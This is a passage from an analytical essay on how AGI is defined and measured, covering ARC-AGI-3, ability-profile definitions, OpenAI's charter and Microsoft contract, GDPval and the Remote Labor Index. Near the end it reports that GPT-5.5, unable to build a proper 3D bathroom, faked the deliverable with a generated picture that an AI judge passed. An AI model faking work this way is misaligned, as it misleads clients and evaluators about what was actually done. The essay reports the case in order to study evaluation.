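Other harnesses contain much more human help. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened and plan with it. Claude models that had done poorly without such help reached about 99%, though only on the easier public games. ARC Prize had found that the effect of this kind of help can vary greatly. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0% on another.

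ARC Prize had expected the number of actions to keep separating people from machines, because it thought even an AI that solved a game would need to explore much more than a person. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. With a margin that large, Astra would probably have done well against the second-best player too. ARC Prize now describes an almost all-or-nothing pattern, in which a leading model plays about as efficiently as people do once it understands a game.

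People are still much cheaper. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus the bonuses.

### Whether laboratories trained towards ARC

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the o3 model tested in December 2024 on 75% of the public training puzzles. The rules allowed this, since Chollet had published those puzzles for training, but it means that o3 had been trained on the format before the test. According to OpenAI, the version it released in April 2025 had no ARC puzzles in its training. It solved about 53% of ARC-AGI-1 at its medium setting. Because it was also a smaller model, comparing the two versions' scores doesn't show how much training on the puzzles had helped.

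The evidence about Google is more indirect. The ARC files store each colour as a number, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, it sent only the numbers and didn't mention ARC, yet the model used the right colour names in its reasoning. So Gemini had almost certainly seen a lot of ARC material. *ARC-AGI-3* leaves open whether this was intentional. It could have happened by accident, because the puzzles and discussions of them are all over the internet.

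The best evidence that a laboratory paid attention to ARC-AGI-3 itself is OpenAI's July article, which was about settings rather than training. In the Standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.78% for GPT-5.6 to 62.7% for Astra, so the harness can't explain the gain. Better general reasoning and practice on similar games could each explain it equally well.

There is therefore good evidence that the test influenced what OpenAI trained on, but much less evidence that the definition did. Training a model on ARC puzzles gives it the kind of prior knowledge that Chollet wanted to control for. Anyone who took the definition as a goal would have tried to make models learn new skills from less data.

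Some researchers outside the big laboratories did try to build systems that learn efficiently. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, considers learning from few examples the most important problem in AI and chose ARC as a way to study it. Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half on a single graphics card, and regards the first ARC as still unbeaten if systems trained on huge amounts of data are excluded. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a solver without a neural network. It uses core knowledge to guide a search for short programs that fit the examples, and it solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Because these researchers designed their systems around learning efficiency and cite it as their reason, their work is fairly strong evidence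 that Chollet's idea can steer research, though their systems are tiny compared with the ones that hold the records.

### A real gap or a missed definition

ARC Prize has replaced its test twice and plans to do so again. One defence is that this was always the plan. Chollet wrote in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. The foundation therefore says that its tests measure the "residual gap" between AI and people. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it warned that a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI, and it kept to this in September by not calling Astra AGI.

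The tests found real weaknesses that other scores did not reveal. In March 2026, models that could do useful programming work scored below 1% on games that some untrained people finished in minutes. But part of that weakness was poor memory between turns. Opus 4.6 could play at least one of the games well when the Duke harness managed its history for it.

Chollet's definition, by contrast, has hardly changed since 2019. If a test had captured it, ARC Prize could have said that a system that passed learns as efficiently as a person. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a benchmark built on one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for that class instead of general intelligence. *PotARCin* (2026) raises a related doubt about ARC-AGI-1, where a system can produce the right grid without learning the rule well enough to use it in closely related ways.

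The more basic difficulty is that none of the three versions measures P, the relevant knowledge a system brought with it. ARC-AGI-3 counts every action Astra took in a game but not what it learned beforehand, and outsiders can't work that out because OpenAI doesn't publish its training data. Astra's score shows that, given what it already knew, it learned these games from fewer moves than people did. That result is impressive and would have surprised the test's designers six months earlier, but Chollet's formula requires the same comparison after subtracting what each player knew at the start.

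The foundation's next test may move further from the formula. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will be about an "invention gap" and will require genuinely new ideas. Most people rarely have such ideas, so they might not find the test easy. An AI could then do badly on it even if it learned new skills as quickly as anyone.

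## Intelligence as a profile of human mental abilities

Psychologists usually judge a person's intelligence from several kinds of tasks. A typical IQ test combines vocabulary, arithmetic, pattern puzzles, memory for digits and speed at simple tasks, and it produces a profile of scores as well as an overall score. Since 2025, two groups of researchers have proposed judging AI in the same way. They would call a system generally intelligent if it matched people across the whole range of human mental abilities, so its weaknesses matter at least as much as its best results.

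### Why test scores go together

In 1904, the English psychologist Charles Spearman showed that pupils who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. At one school, marks in classics correlated at 0.83 with marks in French and, more surprisingly, at 0.66 with the ability to tell musical notes apart. Spearman proposed that a general factor, *g*, contributes to every mental test, along with something specific to each one. Later researchers have repeatedly found these correlations but still disagree about the explanation. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that the same pattern would appear without a general factor if each test drew on many small abilities and any two tests shared some of them.

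Raymond Cattell later split *g* into fluid intelligence, which people use on new problems, and crystallised intelligence, the knowledge they have built up. His student John Horn added further abilities. In 1993, John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 sets of test results and arranged abilities in three layers, with *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and processing speed below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Psychologists call the combined scheme the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, and most major IQ tests now follow it.

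### Ten points for each ability

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turned the CHC model into a standard for machines. Kevin McGrew, one of the paper's 33 authors, is a psychologist who helped develop the model. The paper defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It scores an AI on ten broad abilities, each worth ten points that are divided among narrower abilities.

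The test is a list of tasks with examples. It has no fixed set of questions, so a company can't simply train on the questions. Anyone can try the tasks on a model and grade the answers by hand, using the best benchmarks available at the time, but two graders may give the same model different scores.

| Ability (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
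| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule for sorting cards | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | Recall the name of somebody met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
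| Vision | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The first version of the paper gave GPT-5 a score of 58%. The scoring is fairly coarse. For instance, GPT-4 got zero for reasoning, although it could solve some reasoning problems. A score of 100% is also more demanding than the definition suggests, because Hendrycks and colleagues reserve it for mastery of every area on the list, which most graduates have not achieved.

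GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so its score is a poor guide to current models. A year later, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. In September 2026, AGI Society compared GPT-6 Astra with many proposed tests of AGI and noted that nobody had evaluated Astra directly on some of the proposed dimensions.

The zero for storing memories is the most striking result. A language model normally stops learning when its training ends, so it can't remember an earlier conversation unless the software around it saves a note. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". For example, a coding assistant may reread an entire codebase each time because it can't remember the code, and a model may search the web because it can't reliably recall what it learned in training. They argue that rereading takes a lot of computation and will fail for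 work that depends on weeks of accumulated experience.

### What an average hides

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total can mislead, because a system could score 90% overall with a zero for storing memories. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile. A system that scores 90% on everything would have the same ordinary average but a higher geometric mean. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so a single zero makes it zero.

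| | Even system | Uneven system |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 90% in all ten | 100% in nine, 0% in one |
| Ordinary average | 90% | 90% |
| Geometric mean | 90% | 0% |
| Geometric mean, counting 0% as 0.0001% | 90% | 25% |
| Geometric mean, counting 0% as 0.1% | 90% | 50% |

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objected that an ordinary average lets mathematics make up for amnesia. He used a family of averages that includes both kinds:

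M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, and p controls how far a strength can compensate for a weakness. When p is 1, M is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, M approaches the geometric mean, and when p is −1, M depends almost entirely on the weakest scores. Fourati's coherence score is the average of M as p runs from −1 to 1. With the version of the scores he used, this measure lowered GPT-5's result from 58% to 24% and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

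GPT-5 has a zero among its scores, so its geometric mean should be zero. Fourati reports 16% because he replaced zeros with one in a million to keep them from reducing the whole result to zero. With one in a thousand, the geometric mean would have been about 31%. The coherence score is less sensitive to this choice and would have risen only from 24% to about 29%. Fourati also observes that 24% is close to GPT-5's 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, but this is weak support because percentages on different tests aren't comparable.

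The choice of average would matter to a company that used the score as a target. Fourati imagined a successor to GPT-5 that gets 30% for storing memories and is otherwise the same. Its ordinary average would rise only three points, to 61%, while its geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%. Better hearing could raise the ordinary average by as much, but an engineer trying to raise the geometric mean would fix memory first.

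Neither average fits people very well, though. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form lasting memories of new events after brain surgery in 1953. He still had an IQ of 112 two years later, but he needed other people's care for the rest of his life. A well-educated adult who was born deaf would also lose about ten points on this test, for hearing, but can live and work independently. Either loss lowers the ordinary average slightly and the geometric mean drastically, even though Molaison's was far more disabling. Any formula that gives all ten abilities the same role will likewise score the two losses equally.

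### Google DeepMind's levels and faculties

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) had proposed a similar idea, but without a total score. It rated how well a system performs separately from how wide a range of tasks it can do. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" the 99th. The paper rated Deep Blue a virtuoso at one narrow task, and ChatGPT as general but only "emerging", one level below competent. It discussed what a good set of tests would need but didn't supply one.

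In a March 2026 follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues argued that earlier proposals, including Chollet's and Hendrycks's, covered too little of human cognition and lacked solid comparisons with people. They listed ten faculties, eight of them basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Burnell and colleagues left out speed because it depends partly on hardware, though they would still measure it.

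They proposed testing a system in three stages:

1. Give it many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, vary in format and difficulty, and undergo an independent audit.
2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large and representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.
3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms, and plot the ten results as a profile.

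Burnell and colleagues single out a system that beats the median person on all ten faculties. Most people would not meet this standard. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. If every pair correlated at 0.5, which is plausible for human mental tests, the figure would be one in eleven. The standard also avoids the averaging problem, since a high score on one faculty can't make up for a below-median score on another. But if the tests include both hearing and memory, it requires an above-median score on each, even though Burnell and colleagues allow that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently.

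Burnell and colleagues also disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues about tools. They would test the whole system, including any software its maker has built in, because companies often don't disclose how the parts work and users never interact with the model alone. A model that keeps notes in a file could then do well on memory, which Hendrycks and colleagues would probably consider another contortion. Burnell and colleagues concede that their approach is awkward, because it is like saying that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. If a system may search the web during a history test, the test no longer measures its memory. They would decide which tools to allow for each test and give the human participants the same ones.

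### What the contest produced

Burnell and colleagues thought good tests were scarcest for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public contest on Kaggle, Google's site for data science competitions, to fill those gaps. It offered $200,000, divided into ten awards of $10,000 and four grand prizes of $25,000, and gave entrants a month to build a benchmark.

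Turn Bench, a set of simple games, was one of the winners for executive functions. In *Farm Games*, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them, and the target changes partway through. Anthropic's Claude Haiku once spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake but kept building. In *Battle Games*, the player has to discover which creatures beat which. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba found an excellent match on its third turn, but went back to recheck the bad ones and was still doing so when the rules reversed.

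All five people who tried the battle games found them easy, which makes the models' failures interesting, but five testers fall far short of the representative sample that DeepMind's protocol requires. One of the designers acknowledges in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* that the models might have played better with a differently worded prompt, and that the designer had no evidence that success at the games predicts success at real work.

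Other entries also turned faculties into specific tasks. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes one that tests planning through shift scheduling. *Prajna-Bench* (2026), which tests metacognition, gave seven models 100 items each, and the best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.58. According to nocode.tech's opinion piece *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, one of the grand prizes went to GAUGE, which tests whether a model recognises its own uncertainty. The piece also reports complaints on Hacker News that an AI had written another winning entry, but it offers no further evidence, and an AI could in principle write a good benchmark. The contest produced new tests, but together they don't form the ten-part profile that DeepMind had proposed.

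### Whether human abilities suit machines

IQ tests can be short because human mental abilities correlate. A psychologist who asks someone to repeat a string of digits backwards also learns a little about how well that person reasons. A pocket calculator can store digits perfectly but can't reason at all. Psychologists established the construct validity of their tests by giving them to people, so the tests may not measure the same qualities in a machine.

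There is some evidence of a general factor in language models. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests and found that models that did well on one tended to do well on the others. Larger models tended to do better overall, however, so this factor may partly reflect size. The tests covered knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning, which models learn largely from text, and so couldn't reveal the gaps that Hendrycks and colleagues found in other abilities. In their assessment, GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories, a combination that is extremely rare in people without brain damage.

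Hendrycks and colleagues defend the human model by arguing that people are the only existing example of general intelligence. They also test many narrow abilities directly, which reduces the need to infer one from another. Burnell and colleagues are more cautious. They call their list a starting point, because some human faculties probably won't matter for machines and machines will probably have some that people lack. Their main argument is that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties will probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

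This defence is enough to justify an inventory of what people can do. A system that can't remember yesterday's conversation has a real gap, whether or not memory correlates with anything else in machines. The defence is weaker for a single total score, because adding up abilities that vary independently produces a number that predicts little about any of them. It also doesn't show that a few games can represent "executive functions" in a machine. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to demonstrate how each faculty relates to real-world performance.

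### Whether naming a gap changed the work

Companies were working on most of these gaps before anyone listed them, which suggests that the definition mostly named problems engineers had already run into. OpenAI began testing a memory feature for ChatGPT in February 2024, and at the end of that year Google researchers published Titans, a network design that keeps memorising while in use. In September 2025, OpenAI researchers argued that models make things up partly because benchmarks reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, a problem close to what DeepMind later listed under metacognition. Hendrycks and colleagues connect items on their list to existing projects, including Meta's models of the physical world and the work on spatial understanding at Fei-Fei Li's company, World Labs.

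DeepMind's taxonomy has had a clearer effect on measurement. It came before the contest, the announcement cites it as the reason for holding it, and the company offered money for tests of the faculties it named. The sum was tiny for Google, and it paid for tests rather than changes to a model. A few outsiders also use the taxonomy's terms. *Gubernaut* (2026), which describes a controller that regulates an AI agent's behaviour, uses the ten faculties to specify which parts of the agent the controller affects.

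DeepMind's next public benchmark on Kaggle tests reliability, which is not one of the ten faculties in the taxonomy Kelly had helped to write. Kelly (2026) introduced the set of 544 prompts in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*. Rojas (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the questions are simple and everyday, and that a model has to answer them correctly every time. A company could want such a test without any theory of the human mind, because people stop trusting a product that gets easy questions wrong.

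## Intelligence as doing paid work: OpenAI's charter, its contract and the tests

OpenAI's charter of April 2018 defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition also needs no theory of the human mind. Almost every word of it can be interpreted in more than one way, but it looks easier to test than a definition based on memory or reasoning, because economists already record which jobs people do and what they earn.

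### The charter's wording

"Highly autonomous" rules out a system that needs a person to guide each step, but OpenAI didn't specify how much help is too much. It's unclear, for example, whether a programming agent would qualify if it worked alone for a day and then needed an engineer to check the result. "Systems" is plural, so a thousand programs as narrow as Deep Blue could together satisfy the definition, although none of them would be general.

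"Outperform" could refer to quality, speed or cost. An AI that drafts a slightly worse contract than a lawyer would, for a hundredth of the price, outperforms the lawyer on cost, which would matter to many clients. The "humans" could be average workers, the best workers, or people who use AI themselves, in which case the standard rises whenever the tools improve.

Whether an AI outperforms humans at "most" work depends on how work is measured. Suppose an economy employs 60 care workers at $30,000 a year, 25 accountants at $80,000 and 15 lawyers at $200,000. An AI that outperforms the accountants and the lawyers can do two of the three occupations, which account for about 74% of total pay but only 40% of workers.

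"Economically valuable" normally means that somebody pays for the work, so looking after one's own children doesn't count. Pay also depends on how scarce a skill is. If the AI made accounts and contracts almost free, care work would soon make up nearly all the pay in this small economy, and the same AI would no longer outperform people at most economically valuable work. Anyone applying the definition therefore has to choose which date's prices to use, and OpenAI didn't specify one.

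Finally, "work" seems to include plumbing and nursing, so a system might need a robot body to qualify. People often leave out physical work when they restate the definition. Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, paraphrased OpenAI's definition as doing most economically valuable "cognitive" tasks as well as a human or better. That wording excludes physical work and lets a system qualify by matching humans rather than outperforming them.

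### A promise that depends on the definition

In its charter, OpenAI made a promise that depends on its definition of AGI. It worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for safety precautions, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. OpenAI and the project would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

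OpenAI promises to help a careful rival that is close to building AGI, so when it must help depends on how one reads the definition of AGI. Such a rival might have a model that is about to surpass people at most desk work but can't control a robot. If "work" means desk work, OpenAI should already be helping. If it includes physical work, the rival may be many years away and OpenAI can keep competing. A company would prefer a demanding definition if it wanted to escape the promise, but an easy one if it wanted to announce that it had built AGI.

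The promise had other gaps. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was value-aligned, and the words "typical" and "might" made the two-year trigger an example rather than a rule.

### What the Microsoft contract rewarded

Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traced the definition through OpenAI's public statements about Microsoft, its main investor. In July 2019, OpenAI said that it needed a great deal of money for computing power, but that building a product to raise it would change its focus. It planned instead to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Microsoft's commercial rights would end once OpenAI reached AGI.

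This gave OpenAI a reason both to reach AGI and to announce it, since it would then keep whatever it built afterwards. Microsoft had the opposite interest. Nolan reports that until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft reportedly worried OpenAI would use a strong model as an excuse to declare AGI too soon.

The companies had apparently tried to make the condition more concrete. According to documents that The Information reported on in December 2024, they agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. Nolan's account is compatible with this if OpenAI made the declaration but had to show that it had met the profit test.

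The profit test makes sense as protection for an investor, because Microsoft couldn't lose its rights before OpenAI could repay it. But it is a very odd definition of intelligence, because profit counted whether it came from better models or better marketing. A mediocre chatbot with a billion paying users might pass, while a system that cured several diseases and sold its services at cost would fail. A price war could also delay OpenAI in passing the test without making any model worse.

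In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). If the panel confirmed one, OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods. That access would end in 2030 in any case. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including any that OpenAI built after reaching AGI.

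These terms made a declaration less valuable to OpenAI and much less dangerous to Microsoft. OpenAI now had a reason to collect evidence that would persuade experts, while Microsoft had a reason to want strict experts. Microsoft could also now try to build AGI itself, which gave the definition a new use, because the contract limited how much computing power Microsoft could use if it did so with OpenAI's technology before a declaration.

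The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* noted that the companies had published neither the criteria the experts would use nor the names of any panel members. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also called AGI "not a super useful term" that year, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had dismissed companies' claims to have reached it as "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

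On 27 February 2026, the two companies said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. The incentives therefore stayed the same, and outsiders still couldn't read the definition.

Two months later, the terms of 27 April 2026 removed the condition. OpenAI now pays Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. Willison and The Verge both read the new terms as the end of the AGI clause. OpenAI now gains by selling enough to reach the payment cap early. Neither company gains or loses under these terms if somebody declares AGI, so no payment depended on Brockman's talk of an "AGI era" that September.

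The clause clearly affected who would get the money and gave the two companies something to bargain over, but there is no comparable evidence that it changed how OpenAI trained its models. Even the $100 billion test would have rewarded what a profit-seeking company already wants to do.

### The principles of April 2026

The day before the new terms came out, OpenAI published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a new statement of its aims. The term AGI appears in it twice, without a definition, compared with a dozen times in the charter. The mission is still to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, but Altman wrote mostly about who will control the technology. He set the goal of putting "truly general AI" in the hands of as many people as possible.

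Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, noticed that the promise to help a safer rival was missing from the new principles. The closest replacement is Altman's expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is weaker because it doesn't commit OpenAI to stop competing with anyone. But it is more practical in one respect, because it depends on an unsolved safety problem rather than a rival's progress towards AGI, so nobody has to agree on what AGI is.

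OpenAI does not seem to have withdrawn the charter. Willison wrote on 27 April that its text had not changed since at least March 2019. Altman promised to be open about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but he didn't mention the old pledge, so it is unclear whether the company still considers itself bound by it.

In June, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) moved further from the charter's emphasis. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want", because it would be unfulfilling and dangerous. This is technically consistent with the charter, since "most" work isn't all work and people may keep a job that a machine could do better. But one of their three goals is to give everyone on Earth "a personal AGI", which sounds more like an assistant than a replacement workforce.

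Another of the goals concerns a single occupation, AI research. The Decoder reported in 2025 that Altman and Pachocki wanted a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and that they would define what this meant instead of trying to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. By June 2026, they expected that AI systems might be doing "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028, alongside its staff. This goal is much narrower than most economically valuable work, and a little vaguer than the 2025 version. But OpenAI employs the researchers, so it can see how much of their work the systems take over.

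### What Anthropic and Meta picked out

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, dislikes the term AGI and writes about "powerful AI" instead. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, mathematics and programming. It can use everything a remote worker can, including a keyboard, a mouse and the internet, and it can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies, each thinking perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei summed this up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

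Amodei's description refers to people at the top of a profession, while OpenAI's could refer to ordinary workers. His doesn't require a robot body or paid work. It also includes the number of copies and their speed, which OpenAI left out. A single system that matched a brilliant biologist would be useful, but a million of them might change medicine within a few years. Amodei's essay is about that possibility. A company that took his description as its target would test its models on unsolved scientific problems before routine office work such as processing invoices.

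Meta's version has no threshold. In a July 2025 letter, Mark Zuckerberg promised "personal superintelligence" that would know its users well and help them reach their own goals, probably through devices such as glasses. He contrasted this with companies that wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work. A system that fits his description would spend a lot of time with its user and collect a lot of information about the user's life. That suits Meta, which already sold advertising and smart glasses before the letter. This is one of the clearer cases of a definition written to fit what a company was already doing.

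These descriptions are less stable than they look. In 2026 OpenAI used the phrase "personal AGI", which is very close to Zuckerberg's phrase from 2025, even though OpenAI's charter is the best-known example of the view he was criticising.

### GDPval

OpenAI came closest to testing its own definition with GDPval, named after gross domestic product. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, built it from the economy downwards:

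1. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP.
2. In each sector, they picked about five occupations that pay the most in total wages and consist mainly of digital work. A language model labelled each of an occupation's tasks as digital or not, and at least 60% had to be digital, with more weight on important and frequent tasks. This gave 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers and property managers.
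3. They recruited people with an average of 14 years' experience in these occupations and had them write tasks based on their real work, 30 for each occupation. An average task takes an expert seven hours.
4. Other experts from the same occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's, without labels, and chose the better one or called it a tie. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

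The team graded 220 of the 1,320 tasks this way. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons. GPT-5 won or tied 38.8%, CoinGeek reported. Claude's documents and slides looked better. GPT-5 was more accurate but lost marks for formatting, and more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. Instructing it to check its work and making a few changes to its tools removed the squares and led experts to prefer its work five percentage points more often.

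The grading was only partly blind, because OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes and xAI's Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. Taste also matters in this kind of work, and two human graders agreed only 71% of the time.

Ties count in the model's favour, so a model that wins against the experts as often as it loses scores above 50%. If 14% of comparisons are ties, for example, it scores 57% (43% wins plus 14% ties). By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties, so it beat the experts more than twice as often as it lost to them. On these tasks, it outperformed humans in a fairly plain sense of the charter's words.

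Later results are harder to compare with human performance. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, ran GPT-6 Astra on GDPval tasks in September 2026, but this version of the test ranks models against each other and doesn't produce a win rate against human experts. GPT-6 Astra averaged 24 steps per task, compared with 45 for its predecessor and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1.

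Even a perfect score on GDPval would not satisfy the charter. Workers in its 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, roughly a quarter of all American wages and salaries, so the test does not cover "most" work. The tasks also test very little autonomy. Each one comes with full instructions and all the necessary files, and the model never has to ask a client what they meant. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave the model less context, its results got worse.

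The charter's standard may also be too high for practical purposes, because a model can save money long before it outperforms anyone. Suppose an expert lets a model try a seven-hour task, spends an hour checking the result and redoes the task if the result isn't good enough. If the model succeeds 38.8% of the time, the expert spends an average of 1 + 0.612 × 7 hours, or about 5.3. The arrangement saves time if the model succeeds more than one time in seven. Patwardhan and colleagues found savings of this kind in the scenarios they analysed, though the calculation assumes that the expert can spot bad work in an hour.

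### The Remote Labor Index

A month after GDPval, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), most of them from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, published a test with much more discouraging results in *Remote Labor Index*. The test used jobs that freelancers had already done for paying clients. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, 358 freelancers on Upwork supplied 550 projects, of which 240 were complete and professional enough to keep. These include product animations, architectural plans, music and data analysis. The average project took 29 hours and cost about $630, though half cost $200 or less.

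Three trained evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether it satisfies the client's instructions at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The best agent at launch, from the company Manus, scored 2.5%. Nearly half of the failures involved amateurish work, and more than a third involved unfinished work, such as a video that stopped too early.

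Because almost all the projects failed, the evaluators' 94.4% agreement rate is weak evidence that their grading was more reliable than GDPval's, where the rate was 71%. Two people who each passed 2.5% of the projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The agreement rate will be more informative as scores rise.

Scores have risen quickly:

| Model | Reported | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
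| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

The November figures come from Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2, as cited in Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026). Hinchcliffe warns against reading 41.3% as the share of the world's jobs that AI can take over.

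Some of the improvement comes from the setup in which the models work. Early models had one hour per project and lacked much of the software they needed. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the July 2026 setup, in which a model gets up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI that criticises its work until that AI accepts it or the money runs out. The budget per project was $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run, and $50 for the other models. Better tools can't explain all of the improvement, because Claude Opus 4.5 had already received a longer time limit and more software and scored only about 4%.

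The center also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. After some adjustment, the judge matched people's verdicts on older models, but it then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom as a 3D model and deliver realistic pictures of it. The bathroom it built was misshapen and bare, so it made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. A judge has to open the 3D file to discover this, and current AI agents are still weak at using 3D software. Rewarding models based on this judge's verdicts would probably teach them to fake more pictures.

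### How 74% and 4% can both be right

In February 2026, the best scores were 74% on GDPval and about 4% on the Remote Labor Index, though both tests are meant to measure economically valuable work. Brand and Burnham (2026) compare the tests in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Where the tasks come from | Experts wrote them for the test | Freelancers had sold the work to clients |
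| Typical result | A report, spreadsheet or email | An animation, a 3D design or a piece of music |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Question for the graders | Which is better? | Would a client accept this as at least equal? |

The type of output probably explains most of the gap. Language models learned mainly from text, and GDPval consists mostly of research and writing. The Remote Labor Index leans towards multimedia, partly because evaluators had to be able to inspect the results by looking or listening.

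The length of the projects is a less likely explanation. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates on the Remote Labor Index stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer, whereas METR's time horizon is based on the assumption that AI fails more often on work that takes people longer. Models failed at some quick jobs, such as writing down music by ear, and finished some pieces of digital art and programming that would take a person hours.

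Another limitation of both tests is that a human shouldn't be expected to score 100%. If a second, equally skilled freelancer did the same project, evaluators would sometimes prefer the original. That freelancer might pass only a little more than half the time, so Fable 5.2's 41.3% could be closer to the professional standard than it looks.

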